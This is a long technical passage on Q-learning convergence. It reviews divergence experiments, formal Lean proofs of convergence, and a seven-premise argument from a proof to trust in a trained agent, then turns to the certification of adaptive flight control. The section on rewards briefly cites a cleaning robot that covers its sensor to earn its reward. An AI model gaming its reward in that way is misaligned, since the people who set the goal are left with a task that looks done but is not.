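Liu and colleagues list a later theorem by Zhang and others (2023) that is closer to practice. It covers a neural network trained with a target network, experience replay and epsilon-greedy exploration together.

### How often the values go wrong

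Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether the deadly triad causes trouble in practice. They varied the way the agent computes its targets, the number of real rewards in each target (1, 3 or 10), the size of the network, and how strongly replay favours transitions with large errors. They ran each of the 336 resulting settings three times on each of 57 Atari games, for a total of 57,456 runs of about 20 million frames each.

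With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, no correct value can exceed 100. The researchers called estimates above 100 "soft divergence". It occurred in 61 per cent of the runs that used plain Q-learning without a target network. Target networks made it much less common. With double Q-learning and a target network, it occurred in about 10 per cent of runs.

For plain Q-learning, the number of real rewards in the target had the largest effect on the rate, which was 94 per cent with one reward and 21 per cent with ten. Favouring transitions with large errors raised the rate from 52 to 77 per cent. It was also higher for large networks (67 per cent) than for small ones (53 per cent), although the researchers had expected the opposite.

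No run became unbounded, which in this experiment meant that the numbers never overflowed. This test is lenient because the agents used Adam, an optimiser that limits each weight's change per update to roughly the step size, here 0.0001. Over 1.2 million updates a weight could hardly move by much more than 120, so an overflow was unlikely even if the values would have kept growing. Estimates often passed a million and then typically came back below 100, which is better evidence against unbounded growth.

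The same pattern appears if the values w and 2w in the example are changed to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and the agent learns u as well as w. As u grows, the two values become more nearly equal. Once u exceeds 8, the target for the first state, 0.9 × w(2 + u), is below its current value, so updates no longer raise it. In the experiment by van Hasselt and colleagues, which updated both states equally often, the values first grew and then converged to 0.

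Runs with impossible value estimates usually, but not always, scored worse. Some agents played reasonably well with estimates of around 1,000, presumably because the estimates still ranked the actions roughly correctly. The best setting overall used ten-reward targets and no target network.

In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019), Fu, Kumar and colleagues worked mainly with eight small problems whose correct values they could calculate. They counted a run as divergent if its largest value was more than ten times the correct one, and by this measure only 0.9 per cent of their experiments with function approximation diverged. Small networks often settled on solutions well short of the best they could represent, while large networks came closer.

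So larger networks helped in one study and hurt in the other, but the studies used different methods. Fu and colleagues fitted each set of targets before computing the next, much as a target network does. In the Atari experiments, larger networks hurt mainly in plain Q-learning, and double Q-learning had about the same rate at every size.

Fu and colleagues also found that changes in the data distribution, often blamed for instability, had little relation to performance. Overfitting from too many training steps per sample harmed performance more.

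### Stable without a theorem, unstable with one

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, worked out when a deep Q-learning update is a contraction. For small steps the values change approximately as follows:

new Q = Q + αKD(BQ − Q)

The matrix D contains each pair's share of the replay buffer. Each entry of K measures how much correcting one pair changes the value of another. With a table, K is the identity matrix, so correcting one pair does not change the value of any other.

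The update is a contraction if K stays constant, the step size is small enough, and other state-action pairs have little influence on each pair's value. Their total influence, weighted by how often they come up, must be at most (1−γ)/(1+γ) of the pair's influence on itself, which is 0.5 per cent for γ = 0.99. Achiam and colleagues call this condition extremely restrictive and think ordinary networks are unlikely to produce contractions.

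Yet such networks often train without trouble. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it assumes the influences always combine in the worst way, which may never happen in a particular game. Stable training on 57 games also does not guarantee stability on another game, or in a longer run on the same games.

Achiam and colleagues used their analysis to design an algorithm that cancels the spread of corrections within each batch. It has no target network, and on five simulated robot tasks it performed comparably to two leading methods. With ReLU units, a common type, it still diverged occasionally. The theory did not rule this out, because the cancellation covers only the state-action pairs in the current batch. A lower step size stopped the divergence but reduced performance.

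Even when a theorem applies, a run can look unstable for a long time. Fan and colleagues' bound does not restrict behaviour during the first 527 refits, and tabular Q-learning still overvalued the roulette bets after 100,000 trials.

### Normalisation instead of a target network

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses neither a target network nor a large replay buffer. It relies on layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size.

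The reason it helps is easiest to see for one weight in the last layer, with a feature of size b in the current state and a in the next. Rewards aside, an update changes the weight in proportion to

γab − b²

In the example with w and 2w, a is 2 and b is 1, so the expression equals 0.8 for γ = 0.9 and the weight grows. An ordinary network places no limit on a. Normalisation keeps a to at most 1, so the expression cannot exceed γ²/4, whichever policy collected the data. A pull towards zero slightly stronger than γ²/4 is therefore enough to stop the growth. Gallici and colleagues prove that the remaining effects, from the other layers, become negligible if the network is wide enough. With this pull towards zero, the weights converge to a point where the average update is zero.

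The pull distorts the values, as regularisation does in linear Q-learning. In the one-state example used there, the last-layer weight would converge to about 3.3 instead of 10 for γ = 0.9, and to about 3.9 instead of 100 for γ = 0.99.

Gallici and colleagues recommend using the pull sparingly and use it in their experiments only on Baird's counterexample, so the theorem does not cover their main results. Their agent, PQN, plays many copies of a game at once and learns from the newest data. It reached human-level scores on 40 of the 57 Atari games and matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complex descendant of DQN, while training up to 50 times faster. Adding a buffer of a million transitions left the final performance the same but made training about six times slower.

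A deep network can also become worse at learning even if it doesn't diverge. After long training on changing targets, some networks adapt to new targets more slowly than a freshly initialised network would, which is called loss of plasticity. The wide-network theorems don't cover this effect, because they concern networks whose weights stay so close to their starting values that the features hardly change.

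### Long tasks and current uses

In *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025), Seohong Park argues that more data and computing power do not yet enable Q-learning to solve tasks that require more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Each target contains an estimate, and the errors in these estimates accumulate. If every target is too high by b, the values end up too high by b/(1−γ), which is 100b for γ = 0.99.

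Park and colleagues tested this on simulated robot tasks, including puzzles and mazes, that took over 1,000 steps. They gave the learners up to a billion stored transitions, about 1,000 times the usual amount, and made sure the data contained enough information to solve the tasks. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and performance often levelled off far below the optimum.

Shortening the chain of estimates was the only remedy that helped throughout, which is stronger evidence that accumulated errors are to blame than the failures alone. Two of the four methods, one that imitates the data and one that learns from whole trajectories, do not build their targets from their own estimates the way Q-learning does. Using ten real rewards in each target reduces the error in the example above from 100b to about 10b, but Park notes that such methods reduce the problem only by a constant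 factor.

*Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, a later commentary, also describes the error as compounding along the chain. Another possible explanation is that longer tasks have many more states. Q-learning has to value every state in its data, whereas a method that learns only from its current policy can concentrate on the states that policy visits. Park's huge datasets make a simple shortage of data less likely, but they do not fully separate the two explanations.

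Korkmaz argues in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* that the method that does best with little data won't necessarily do best with a lot, so comparisons on small amounts of data can't show which method is better overall.

According to Park, methods that learn from fresh data under the current policy dominate the training of language models, where new attempts are easy to generate. Q-learning and related methods are more attractive where data is hard to collect, as in robotics, because they can reuse old experience. Using one such method, a four-legged robot learned to walk in the real world in 20 minutes. For robots with continuous movements, a second network usually picks the action because the program can't compare every possible one. Fan and colleagues note that medical researchers also use Q-learning to plan treatments that change as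 a patient's illness develops.

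## From a proof to a claim about one trained agent

An engineer who knows that Q-learning converges may want to conclude that a particular agent can be trusted. Because Q-learning has a formal convergence guarantee, Van Wesel and Goodloe assume that their automatic gearbox controller will converge. They list this as an assumption because they concede that such guarantees might not hold in practice.

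Written out in full, the argument has seven premises:

1. The convergence theorem is true.
2. The program runs the algorithm that the theorem describes.
3. The conditions of the theorem held during training.
4. Training was long enough to make the errors in the table small.
5. An agent with a nearly correct table behaves nearly optimally.
6. Optimal behaviour for the programmed reward is what people want.
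7. The world in which the agent works matches the one in which it trained.

The convergence proof establishes only premise 1. Premise 5 has a separate short proof, and the other five are claims about a particular program, training run or place of use. If each premise had a 95 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, all seven would hold with a probability of about 70 per cent. Certainty about premise 1 would raise this to about 74 per cent. An agent can also work well when a premise fails, as DQN did on many Atari games, so these figures measure the argument's support for the claim, not the chance that the agent is good.

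### 1. The theorem is true

Some published proofs in this field contain mistakes, and Zhang gives three examples. One is a 2012 analysis by Degris and others, the paper with the erratum mentioned earlier. Wan and others, proving their main result in 2021, pointed out that an earlier peer-reviewed paper had offered only a pseudo-proof of it. The first edition of Borkar's textbook on stochastic approximation had a major gap, which the second edition describes and repairs. Zhang adds that experts know of other gaps that nobody has documented.

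The Q-learning theorem is less likely to be wrong than most theorems, because it has been proved in several different ways. A proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can provide even stronger evidence. Its users have to trust only a small core, called the kernel.

*CertRL* (2020) used the proof assistant Coq to check the convergence of value iteration and policy iteration, which find an optimal policy when the whole MDP is known and don't involve random samples. In *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022) used Coq to check a theorem that Aryeh Dvoretzky proved in 1956. The theorem concerns a number that changes in steps, where each step is the sum of a move that depends on the past and noise with mean zero. Roughly, if the moves bring the number closer to a target by amounts that add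 up to infinity, and the variances of the noise have a finite sum, the number converges to the target with probability 1. Vajjha and colleagues chose this theorem partly because it implies the convergence of Q-learning, but they did not formalise the proof of that implication.

In a 2024 thesis, Mark Chevallier proved the same theorem in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and thought that a convergence proof for Q-learning was then very close. Zhang disagrees. Convergence would follow easily from Dvoretzky's theorem if each state-action pair had its own visit counter. But when the whole table shares one step-size schedule, the proof must first show that the step sizes at each pair's visits add up to infinity, which requires a formal theory of the agent's random path.

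Zhang finished the first machine-checked proof for Q-learning in November 2025, using the proof assistant Lean 4. The theorem has these hypotheses:

- There are finitely many states and actions, γ is at least 0 and below 1, and the reward is a fixed function of the state and action.
- The behaviour policy never changes.
- Under this policy, the sequence of state-action pairs is irreducible (every pair can eventually lead to every other) and aperiodic (the possible return times to a pair have no common divisor above 1).
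- The step size at time t is (t + 2)^(−ν) for some ν strictly between 2/3 and 1, whichever pair the agent visits.

The table then converges to Q* with probability 1. Zhang also checked a version for independent samples, which allows any step sizes that meet the Robbins–Monro conditions.

The proof needs a smooth measure of the error, and the largest error in the table is not smooth. Zhang therefore raises the size of every error to a high power p, adds the results and takes the pth root, which for large p is close to the largest error. The p required depends on the MDP. With 1,000 pairs visited equally often and γ = 0.9, an average update with a step size of 1 is guaranteed to reduce the largest error only to 0.9999 of its previous value, and p has to exceed about 69,000. The proof still holds with so large a p, because it requires only that a suitable p exists.

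These hypotheses exclude random rewards, and they exclude the gearbox because its epsilon-greedy controller changes its behaviour as it learns. An engineer who relies on the theorem for such an agent is relying on Tsitsiklis's 1994 proof, and no source cited here reports a machine check of that proof.

Zhang began with no knowledge of Lean and wrote roughly 10,000 lines in three months of part-time work. About 1,000 of those lines prove that the expected later updates can be computed from the transition probabilities, which people find obvious. Language models explained Lean, searched its library and proved small lemmas. But Zhang judged that they could not have done the project alone or with little help, because they could not reliably turn a theorem into a formal statement. Even Gauss, an AI agent that formalised a major theorem about prime numbers, worked from an 83-page plan written by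 people.

Much of this assessment is now out of date. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Gauss still started from a plan prepared by people for a proof about packing spheres in eight dimensions. For the 24-dimensional case, Gauss's developers gave it only the published paper, and Scientific American reports that it produced about 120,000 lines of Lean code.

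*ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) comes closer to Q-learning. Its system of AI agents formally describes an algorithm, states its convergence theorem and proves it. The system produced 490,693 lines of Lean for 33 developments in stochastic optimisation, and the work exposed 28 wrong formulas, gaps and mismatches in the published sources. In one case, a proof about a training method called SAM assumes that random noise of a certain size does not reduce the average loss, but then applies this assumption to smaller noise. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample in which the average loss is 0.4 without noise, 0.473 with the larger noise and 0.382 with the smaller. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes another AI system, which found a gap in a proof published at a leading theoretical computer science conference.

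Machine-checked proofs have also become cheap. In *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI*, Clason, Helin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a library of more than 22,000 lines, and they estimate that a three-month premium subscription would have been enough. It is therefore realistic to ask for a proof of the exact version of the theorem that an engineer uses, including one with a changing behaviour policy, which Zhang expected to need major additions.

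People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so its library uses conventional values where none makes sense. For example, it assigns an infinite-dimensional space the dimension 0 when the answer must be a natural number. Clason and colleagues found that one of their formal lemmas did not cover infinite-dimensional spaces for this reason, although the original lemma did. A theorem about Q-learning could have a similar error. Lean's library assigns the value 0 to a divergent infinite sum, so under a careless definition, rewards of 1 on every step would total 0 when γ = 1.

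Clason and colleagues also required a concrete example that meets the hypotheses of each theorem, which revealed that one textbook theorem has a hypothesis much more restrictive than it looks. According to the textbook, every rule it considers for choosing a certain parameter meets this hypothesis, but rules that depend only on the noise level meet it only in trivial cases. An example for Zhang's theorem is easy to find, since an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two buttons meets every hypothesis.

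People also make mistakes when they translate theorems into Lean. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 statements that people translated and reviewed, and AI audits later found errors in 11 of them. The audits also found that the published theorem in each of seven other papers was false as stated because an assumption was missing, though usually a trivial one.

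A written proof can be wrong even when its theorem has been faithfully formalized and the formal proof has been checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof incorrectly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). This does not weaken Premise 1, which depends only on the theorem. But an engineer who takes a constant or an intermediate bound from a written proof needs separate evidence for it.

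### 2. The program runs the proved algorithm

Zhang's Lean definitions use exact real numbers, so Lean marks them as noncomputable, meaning it cannot run them. The program that trains an agent is separate code that uses rounded numbers.

Rounding alone can stop Q-learning from converging to the correct value. With one state, one action, a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the correct value is 10. Suppose the entry starts at 0 and the step sizes are 1/n. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.0000005 apart, and the computer rounds away any update smaller than half that distance. The updates become that small after about a million visits, and the entry stays at about 7.7 for ever. In the 64-bit format, the entry gets stuck only after about 45 trillion visits.

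A coding error can make the program converge to the wrong table. Suppose an agent can either finish, which earns 1 and ends the episode, or work, which earns 0.5 and leaves it in the same state. With γ = 0.9, finishing is worth 1 and working is worth 5. Many simulators start a new episode automatically, and a careless program then treats the new starting state as the result of finishing. It therefore solves a different MDP, in which episodes never end. The entry for finishing converges to 10 and the entry for working to 9.5, so the agent finishes at once and earns 1 instead of 5.

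Programmers also deliberately change algorithms while citing the same proof. For example, early proofs used visit counters, but practitioners rarely use them. The proof and the algorithm can also differ within a published paper. Wang and colleagues found that the proof for MARS, an optimisation method, omits a clipping step that the algorithm performs. For another method, SPIDER, the theorem names one of two options and the proof uses the other. According to the slides for *CertRL*, implementers of value iteration and policy iteration usually take convergence for granted.

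The simplest evidence for premise 2 is a test on small worlds whose correct values are known. Running the program on the world with finishing and working would expose the coding error within minutes, because the output should be 1 and 5. Comparing runs in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic would help reveal rounding problems. A proof that the code follows the formal definition to within a stated rounding error would be stronger evidence.

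Formal methods are limited when a program interacts with something outside it. *TorchLean* (2026) defines a small grid world and its Bellman operator inside Lean, where people can prove theorems about them. An external simulator supplies only records of what happened, and Lean checks that they have the right format. A correctly formatted record can still come from a simulator with the wrong transition probabilities.

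### 3. The conditions held during training

A design can easily break one of the conditions, as the gearbox example does. It divides the large reward for reaching 30 metres per second by the time taken, and gives a large penalty if the car has not reached that speed after 40 seconds. But the state includes only the speed, engine speed and gear, not the elapsed time. The same action in the same state can therefore earn different rewards depending on how long the car has been driving, so the process is not an MDP with this definition of the state.

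The sensors cause a similar problem. Van Wesel and Goodloe assume that readings are accurate to within 5 per cent, which is 1.5 metres per second at full speed. The rounded speed can then be off by one or two rows of the table, so the state the agent reads from its sensors is not always its true state.

Adding the elapsed seconds to the state would fix the reward. With 31 speeds, 11 engine bands, five gears and three actions, the table would grow from 5,115 entries to 209,715, and each entry would get fewer visits. A designer could instead subtract a small amount from the reward at every step, which also encourages speed and doesn't require adding time to the state.

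Anyone who compares the reward function with the list of state variables can see that the clock is missing, but no training curve would show it. The evidence for the remaining conditions is the kind described earlier, such as visit counts, sums of step sizes and an argument that the visits would continue.

### 4. Training was long enough

Van Wesel and Goodloe require both guaranteed convergence and a bounded convergence rate for the gearbox. The classical theorem addresses only the guarantee. A finite-time bound addresses the rate, but the known bounds are usually too loose to use for setting a training budget.

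If the engineer can calculate the average result of each action, for example from the code of a simulator, there is a better way. Apply the Bellman operator once to the finished table Q and record the largest change in any entry, d. Let e be the largest error in the table. The distance from Q to Q* is at most the distance from Q to BQ plus the distance from BQ to Q*. The first of these is d, and the second is at most γe because B is a contraction and leaves Q* unchanged. So

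e ≤ d + γe, which gives e ≤ d/(1 − γ)

In the world with one action and a correct value of 10, an entry of 9 becomes 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 after one application. The change is 0.1, so the error is at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, which equals the actual error.

This calculation applies to any table, including one that somebody typed in by hand. An engineer who has done it correctly no longer needs premises 1 to 4 to show that the table is accurate. If the engineer has to estimate the averages from samples, the result has statistical error.

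### 5. Accurate values give a good policy

Suppose every entry in the table is within ε of its correct value, and the agent takes the action a with the highest entry. Let a* be the action that is best according to Q*. The true value of a is at most ε below its entry. Its entry is at least as high as the entry for a*, which is at most ε below the true value of a*. Therefore

Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 2ε

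One such choice costs at most 2ε if the agent acts optimally afterwards. But the agent will use the same table for its next choice. Let L be the largest discounted reward that it can lose from any starting state. The loss consists of at most 2ε from the current choice and at most γL from everything that follows, so

L ≤ 2ε + γL, which gives L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.2/0.01 = 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 100, so an error of 0.1 in the table can lower the policy's value by up to a fifth of that maximum.

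That loss can occur in a problem with one state and two buttons that pay 1 and 0.8. Pressing the better button forever is worth 100. Pressing the other once and then switching to the better one forever is worth 0.8 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.8. If the entry for the better button is 0.1 too low and the entry for the other is 0.1 too high, both are 99.9, and an agent that breaks the tie the wrong way earns 0.8 on every step, which is worth 80. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, ε has to be 0.005. Under the finite-time bounds that grow like 1/ε², this takes about 400 times as many samples as an error of 0.1.

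The table may support a stronger conclusion than the general bound does. If the highest entry in a state exceeds every other by more than 2ε, its action must be the best one. An engineer who has a bound on ε can check this state by state, and needs the general bound only if some state fails the check. Running the greedy policy many times gives further evidence that does not depend on ε.

All of this applies to an agent that acts greedily. If the gearbox kept exploring after delivery by taking a random action one time in ten, then in first gear it would try to shift down on about one decision in 30, however accurate its table was. Van Wesel and Goodloe propose a monitor that intercepts forbidden actions and makes the controller choose again.

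The bound also describes an average over possible futures. An agent with a small loss in expected reward can still have a rare, severe failure, unless the reward penalizes that failure heavily enough.

### 6. The optimum for the stated reward is what people want

An agent can learn the optimal policy for the wrong reward, like the cleaning robot that covers its sensor. Even a sensible reward may not express a safety requirement. Van Wesel and Goodloe suggest requirements such as a probability of at most one in 100,000 that the gearbox drives the engine above 6,000 revolutions per minute, but the learning program only subtracts a penalty when an action would break the gearbox.

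Suppose a risky shift gains 1 point and the penalty for damage is 1,000. The optimal policy then makes the shift whenever the risk of damage is below one in 1,000, even though the permitted risk is only one in 100,000. To rule out risks above the permitted level, the penalty would have to be at least 100,000 for a gain of 1 point, and higher for larger gains. Better convergence would only make the agent take these risks more consistently.

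The evidence for this premise has to come from outside the programmed reward, because the reward itself is in question and a high score under it does not count. An engineer can state the requirements separately and test the finished policy against them, and people who understand the task can watch the agent in unusual situations.

### 7. The world of use matches the world of training

According to the theorem, the table converges to the optimal values of the MDP that produced the training data. If the car trains on flat roads, the table converges to the optimal values for flat roads.

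Van Wesel and Goodloe assume that the gearbox will not be used on slopes steeper than 20 per cent, but slopes within that limit could still matter. A 20 per cent slope reduces the car's acceleration by about 1.9 metres per second squared, and a car that reaches 30 metres per second in 15 seconds on the flat averages only 2. A shift that works well on the flat could therefore leave the car hardly accelerating on the hill. The state does not include the slope, so the controller would use the same entries in both places.

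Van Wesel and Goodloe arrange their assumptions in layers, from the environment through the sensors and other hardware to the data and the algorithm. A failure in one layer can undermine the layers that depend on it. For example, a sensor may be accurate only within a certain temperature range. On a colder day its readings would be inaccurate, and the controller would look up the wrong rows of its table even though the table had converged.

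Tests under the expected conditions of use are the most direct evidence, and monitoring can add to them once the agent is in use. With a table, the system can easily store how often the agent visited each state in training and hand control to a conventional gearbox program when the count is low. This would catch an unfamiliar engine speed but miss the hill, because every speed, engine band and gear on the hill also occurs on the flat. Detecting the hill would require comparing the car's acceleration with what it was in training.

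### The case for the proof as evidence

Even with so many other premises to establish, the theorem is useful because it covers every finite MDP that meets its conditions, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. No amount of testing can provide this coverage, since an engineer who tries Q-learning on 1,000 different MDPs learns only what happened on those 1,000.

It also rules out a class of design errors that tests can miss. Suppose a programmer uses step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. They shrink, the table settles and the learning curve goes flat. But their sum is finite, and half the weight stays on the starting value forever:

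(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2

If an action always ends the episode with a reward of 10 and its entry starts at 0, the entry converges to 5. A test that started the entry near 10 would not reveal the problem. Anyone trying to prove convergence would find it when the proof required the step sizes to have an infinite sum.

The theorem helps an engineer find the cause of a failure. If the table moves away from the known values on a small test world and stays away, either the program contains an error or one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. With a neural network, the method itself could also cause the failure, and the engineer might spend weeks looking for a mistake that does not exist.

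Outsiders can check the proof without access to the company, its data or the agent. Zhang's code is public, and *RL Theory in Lean* lists the few commands that download it and recheck every step. But to repeat 1,000 test drives, outsiders would need the controller and the simulator.

Finally, engineers can use the theorem's conditions to decide what to record. Without the theorem, they would have little reason to add up the step sizes for each state-action pair, and the values in the table could still depend on their starting values without anyone noticing.

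An engineer can most easily use the convergence theorem to support a claim about a trained agent when the agent learned a small Q-table in a simulator with readable code. But in that setting the engineer can also bound the table's error without the theorem, by applying the Bellman operator to the finished table. When the transition probabilities are unknown, it is harder both to do this check and to show that the theorem's conditions held. The proof is therefore most useful before training, when there is no finished table to check and the engineer has to decide which algorithm to run and what to measure while it runs.

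## Convergence proofs in aircraft certification and AI safety cases

NASA engineers were asking for proofs that learning software converges twelve years before van Wesel and Goodloe described their gearbox. The software was for adaptive flight control, in which a program adjusts an aircraft's controller during flight. If a control surface jams, the program is supposed to learn to fly with the ones that still work.

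The theorems in this field differ from the Q-learning theorem because an adaptive controller is usually designed to follow a desired motion, and it does not learn the values of actions from rewards. But the inference has the same form. Engineers start with a proof of what learning does under stated conditions and want to conclude that a particular aircraft is safe. Some AI safety researchers now hope to reason this way about language models, using a third set of theorems.

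### What aviation engineers asked for

In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (2005), Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues argued that the real difficulty in certifying learning software is proving that the learning converges, is fast enough and stays stable. An aircraft may need useful results within a few seconds. Many people thought such software would be hard to certify because its behaviour changes, but the group pointed out that it behaves identically if it starts from the same settings and receives the same inputs. Identical starting settings are unrealistic, however, because a pilot may restart the controller in mid-flight.

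A controller can stop learning because it is doing well. Once the aircraft is flying as intended, the control inputs hardly change, and most of the variation in the measurements is sensor noise. The controller may then fit its model of the aircraft to that noise. To prevent this, engineers can add small disturbances to the control inputs. These serve the same purpose as exploration in Q-learning, but they make performance slightly worse.

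In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) compared adaptive control with DO-178B, the guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used for airborne software. Six of 25 topics in the guidance, including performance requirements and test cases, were harder to satisfy for adaptive software. A critical gap was the lack of a reliable procedure for verifying that the software learns the correct solution in an acceptable time.

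Control engineers usually prove stability by Lyapunov's method, which means finding a quantity V that is positive whenever the system is away from its target and never increases. Suppose the error x follows dx/dt = −x. Then V = x² always falls, and the error shrinks to a tenth in 2.3 seconds. If the error instead follows dx/dt = −0.001x, V still always falls, but the same reduction takes 38 minutes. Jacklin objected that such proofs guarantee that learning is eventually stable but don't show how fast it converges, and the classical Q-learning theorem has the same limitation.

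The proofs also need a mathematical model of the aircraft, and damage can change how the aircraft behaves. Certification officials may also give little weight to an argument that only specialists understand. Jacklin thought it "highly possible" that Lyapunov analysis would never provide the assurance that certification needs, and expected more from detailed simulation. But simulation cannot cover every case. Trying five values for each of ten parameters takes 5¹⁰ runs, or almost 10 million, and certifiers often want failure rates below one in a billion.

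### Stable in the model, unstable in practice

By 2008, control engineers had known for about 25 years that a correct stability proof could mislead them. In papers from 1982 and 1985, Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein took adaptive controllers with stability proofs and simulated them on systems with fast dynamics the proofs had left out. In an aircraft, such dynamics might come from a bending wing or a slow actuator.

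Their best-known example has the simplified model

dy/dt = −y + 2u

where y is the output and u is the control signal. If the controller sets u = −Ky, the output follows dy/dt = −(1 + 2K)y, which is stable for every positive K. An adaptive program could therefore raise K as far as it liked. With the fast dynamics included, the equation becomes

y‴ + 31y″ + 259y′ + (229 + 458K)y = 0

where each prime is a derivative with respect to time. A standard test shows that this is stable only if 229 + 458K is less than 31 × 259, so K has to stay below about 17.

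A small, persistent disturbance is enough to push K past that limit. The program changes K in proportion to the error times the output, while a second setting removes the average error. If the command is constant, the average of that product is then the mean square of the fluctuations the disturbance causes in the output. This is always positive, so K keeps rising slowly. Once it passes 17, the output begins to oscillate more and more widely.

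The stability proofs were correct, but they assumed a complete simplified model and no disturbances. Researchers responded by changing the algorithms. The NASA presentation *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) lists two common remedies: damping, which works like regularisation in linear Q-learning, and projection. In the example, limiting K to 10 would prevent the instability, but an engineer with only the simplified model would not know that 10 was safe and 20 was not.

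Both remedies make the aircraft follow commands less accurately, and Nguyen adds that stability can still be a problem if the aircraft's dynamics change substantially.

### The X-15 accident

Nguyen cites the crash of NASA's X-15 research aircraft on 15 November 1967 as an example of poor robustness. The controller had no stability proof, so the crash was not a case of such a proof failing. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, who reconstructed the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), date the development of formal methods for adaptive control from 1970 onwards.

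The aircraft's MH-96 controller strengthened its responses until it detected oscillations that suggested instability, then weakened them. It had flown extensively with great success. Pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the two X-15s with fixed settings.

On the fatal flight, an electrical disturbance at an altitude of about 26 km slightly degraded the controls. The aircraft drifted off its heading, reached 81 km and went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot recovered from the spin, but the aircraft was then in a steep dive, and the controller began to oscillate, which prevented further recovery. The X-15 broke up at about 20 km.

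Dydek and colleagues simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft crashed with the MH-96 but recovered and completed the manoeuvre with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with today's controllers.

That conclusion goes well beyond the simulation. The researchers had no recorded flight data from the crash, and the 80 per cent loss was their own assumption. The real aircraft recovered from its spin, but their simulated one never did. The modern controller also measured more of the aircraft's motion and had a redesigned non-adaptive part, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from designing for a proof. It does show that a controller designed with modern theory can handle a failure that the MH-96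 could not handle in the same simulation.

### Turning assumptions into monitors

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) gave proofs a larger role than Jacklin had. NASA and Honeywell carried out the study for the FAA, but it is not FAA policy. It found that testing alone could not be enough, because the learned settings can take infinitely many values and engineers may not know what output to expect from a test. It therefore recommended relying more on mathematical analysis and simulation.

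Its first safety objective for an adaptive flight controller is stability and convergence. The developer should prove both, state the proof's assumptions, such as linear aircraft dynamics, and set a maximum convergence time. Monitors check for violations during flight, and the requirements specify how the system recovers if a monitor raises an alarm. In the Rohrs example, a monitor could switch off the adaptation as soon as K left a range known to be safe.

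The study also lists the assumption that the controller works in continuous time, whereas a computer updates its output in steps. Under the equation dx/dt = −30x, x shrinks rapidly towards zero. But a program that follows the equation in steps of a tenth of a second, using the simplest method, multiplies x by 1 − 30 × 0.1 = −2 at each step, so the magnitude of x grows without bound. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend analysing digital controllers with discrete-time models.

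Some of the methods they call for did not exist. Engineers had no way to divide the possible learned settings into a manageable number of classes, or to measure how much of their range a verification had covered.

Much of the difficulty disappears if learning stops before the aircraft flies. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a neural network that two companies, Goodrich and Barron Associates, trained to convert fuel sensor readings into fuel quantities. The developers checked its accuracy on separate data, showed that its nonlinear behaviour stayed within acceptable limits and then fixed its weights. The remaining concerns were much the same as for conventional software. Once the weights are fixed, an assessor can check the trained network directly, as with a finished Q-table.

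According to Nguyen, no adaptive flight control software had been certified for commercial airspace by January 2018. Jacklin had reported the same ten years earlier, and none of the sources cited here that were published after Nguyen's reports a certification. Nguyen still listed the difficulty of proving stability as a gap, and knew of no formal method for verifying that the software's settings converge to the correct solution within a given time. Aircraft do use gain scheduling, in which engineers calculate fixed settings for different flight conditions in advance and the controller switches between them.

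The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later. It also assumes that learning ends before approval. A Q-learning program that kept updating its table in flight would therefore fall outside the guidance for both reasons.

### Assurance cases for reinforcement learning

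An assurance case need not rely on convergence. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) outlines one for a system that keeps learning while in use. The developer has to show that the system is always in a safe configuration, changing safely to another, moving safely to a fail-safe state, or already in that state. Such a system would be safe even if its learning never converged. A convergence proof could not replace this argument, because a system could still cause harm before it converges.

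Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, propose a more detailed method called AMLAS-RL. It adapts AMLAS, an existing framework for machine learning in autonomous systems, and has six stages:

1. Define the system, its surroundings and the safety requirements for the learning component.
2. Translate these into requirements that the developers can implement.
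3. Decide what data the agent needs, and plan its training, testing and verification.
4. Design the reward function, then train and test the agent.
5. Have a separate team verify the trained agent, using a plan the developers have not seen.
6. Integrate the agent into the full system and test it in realistic scenarios.

If a requirement fails, the team returns to an earlier stage.

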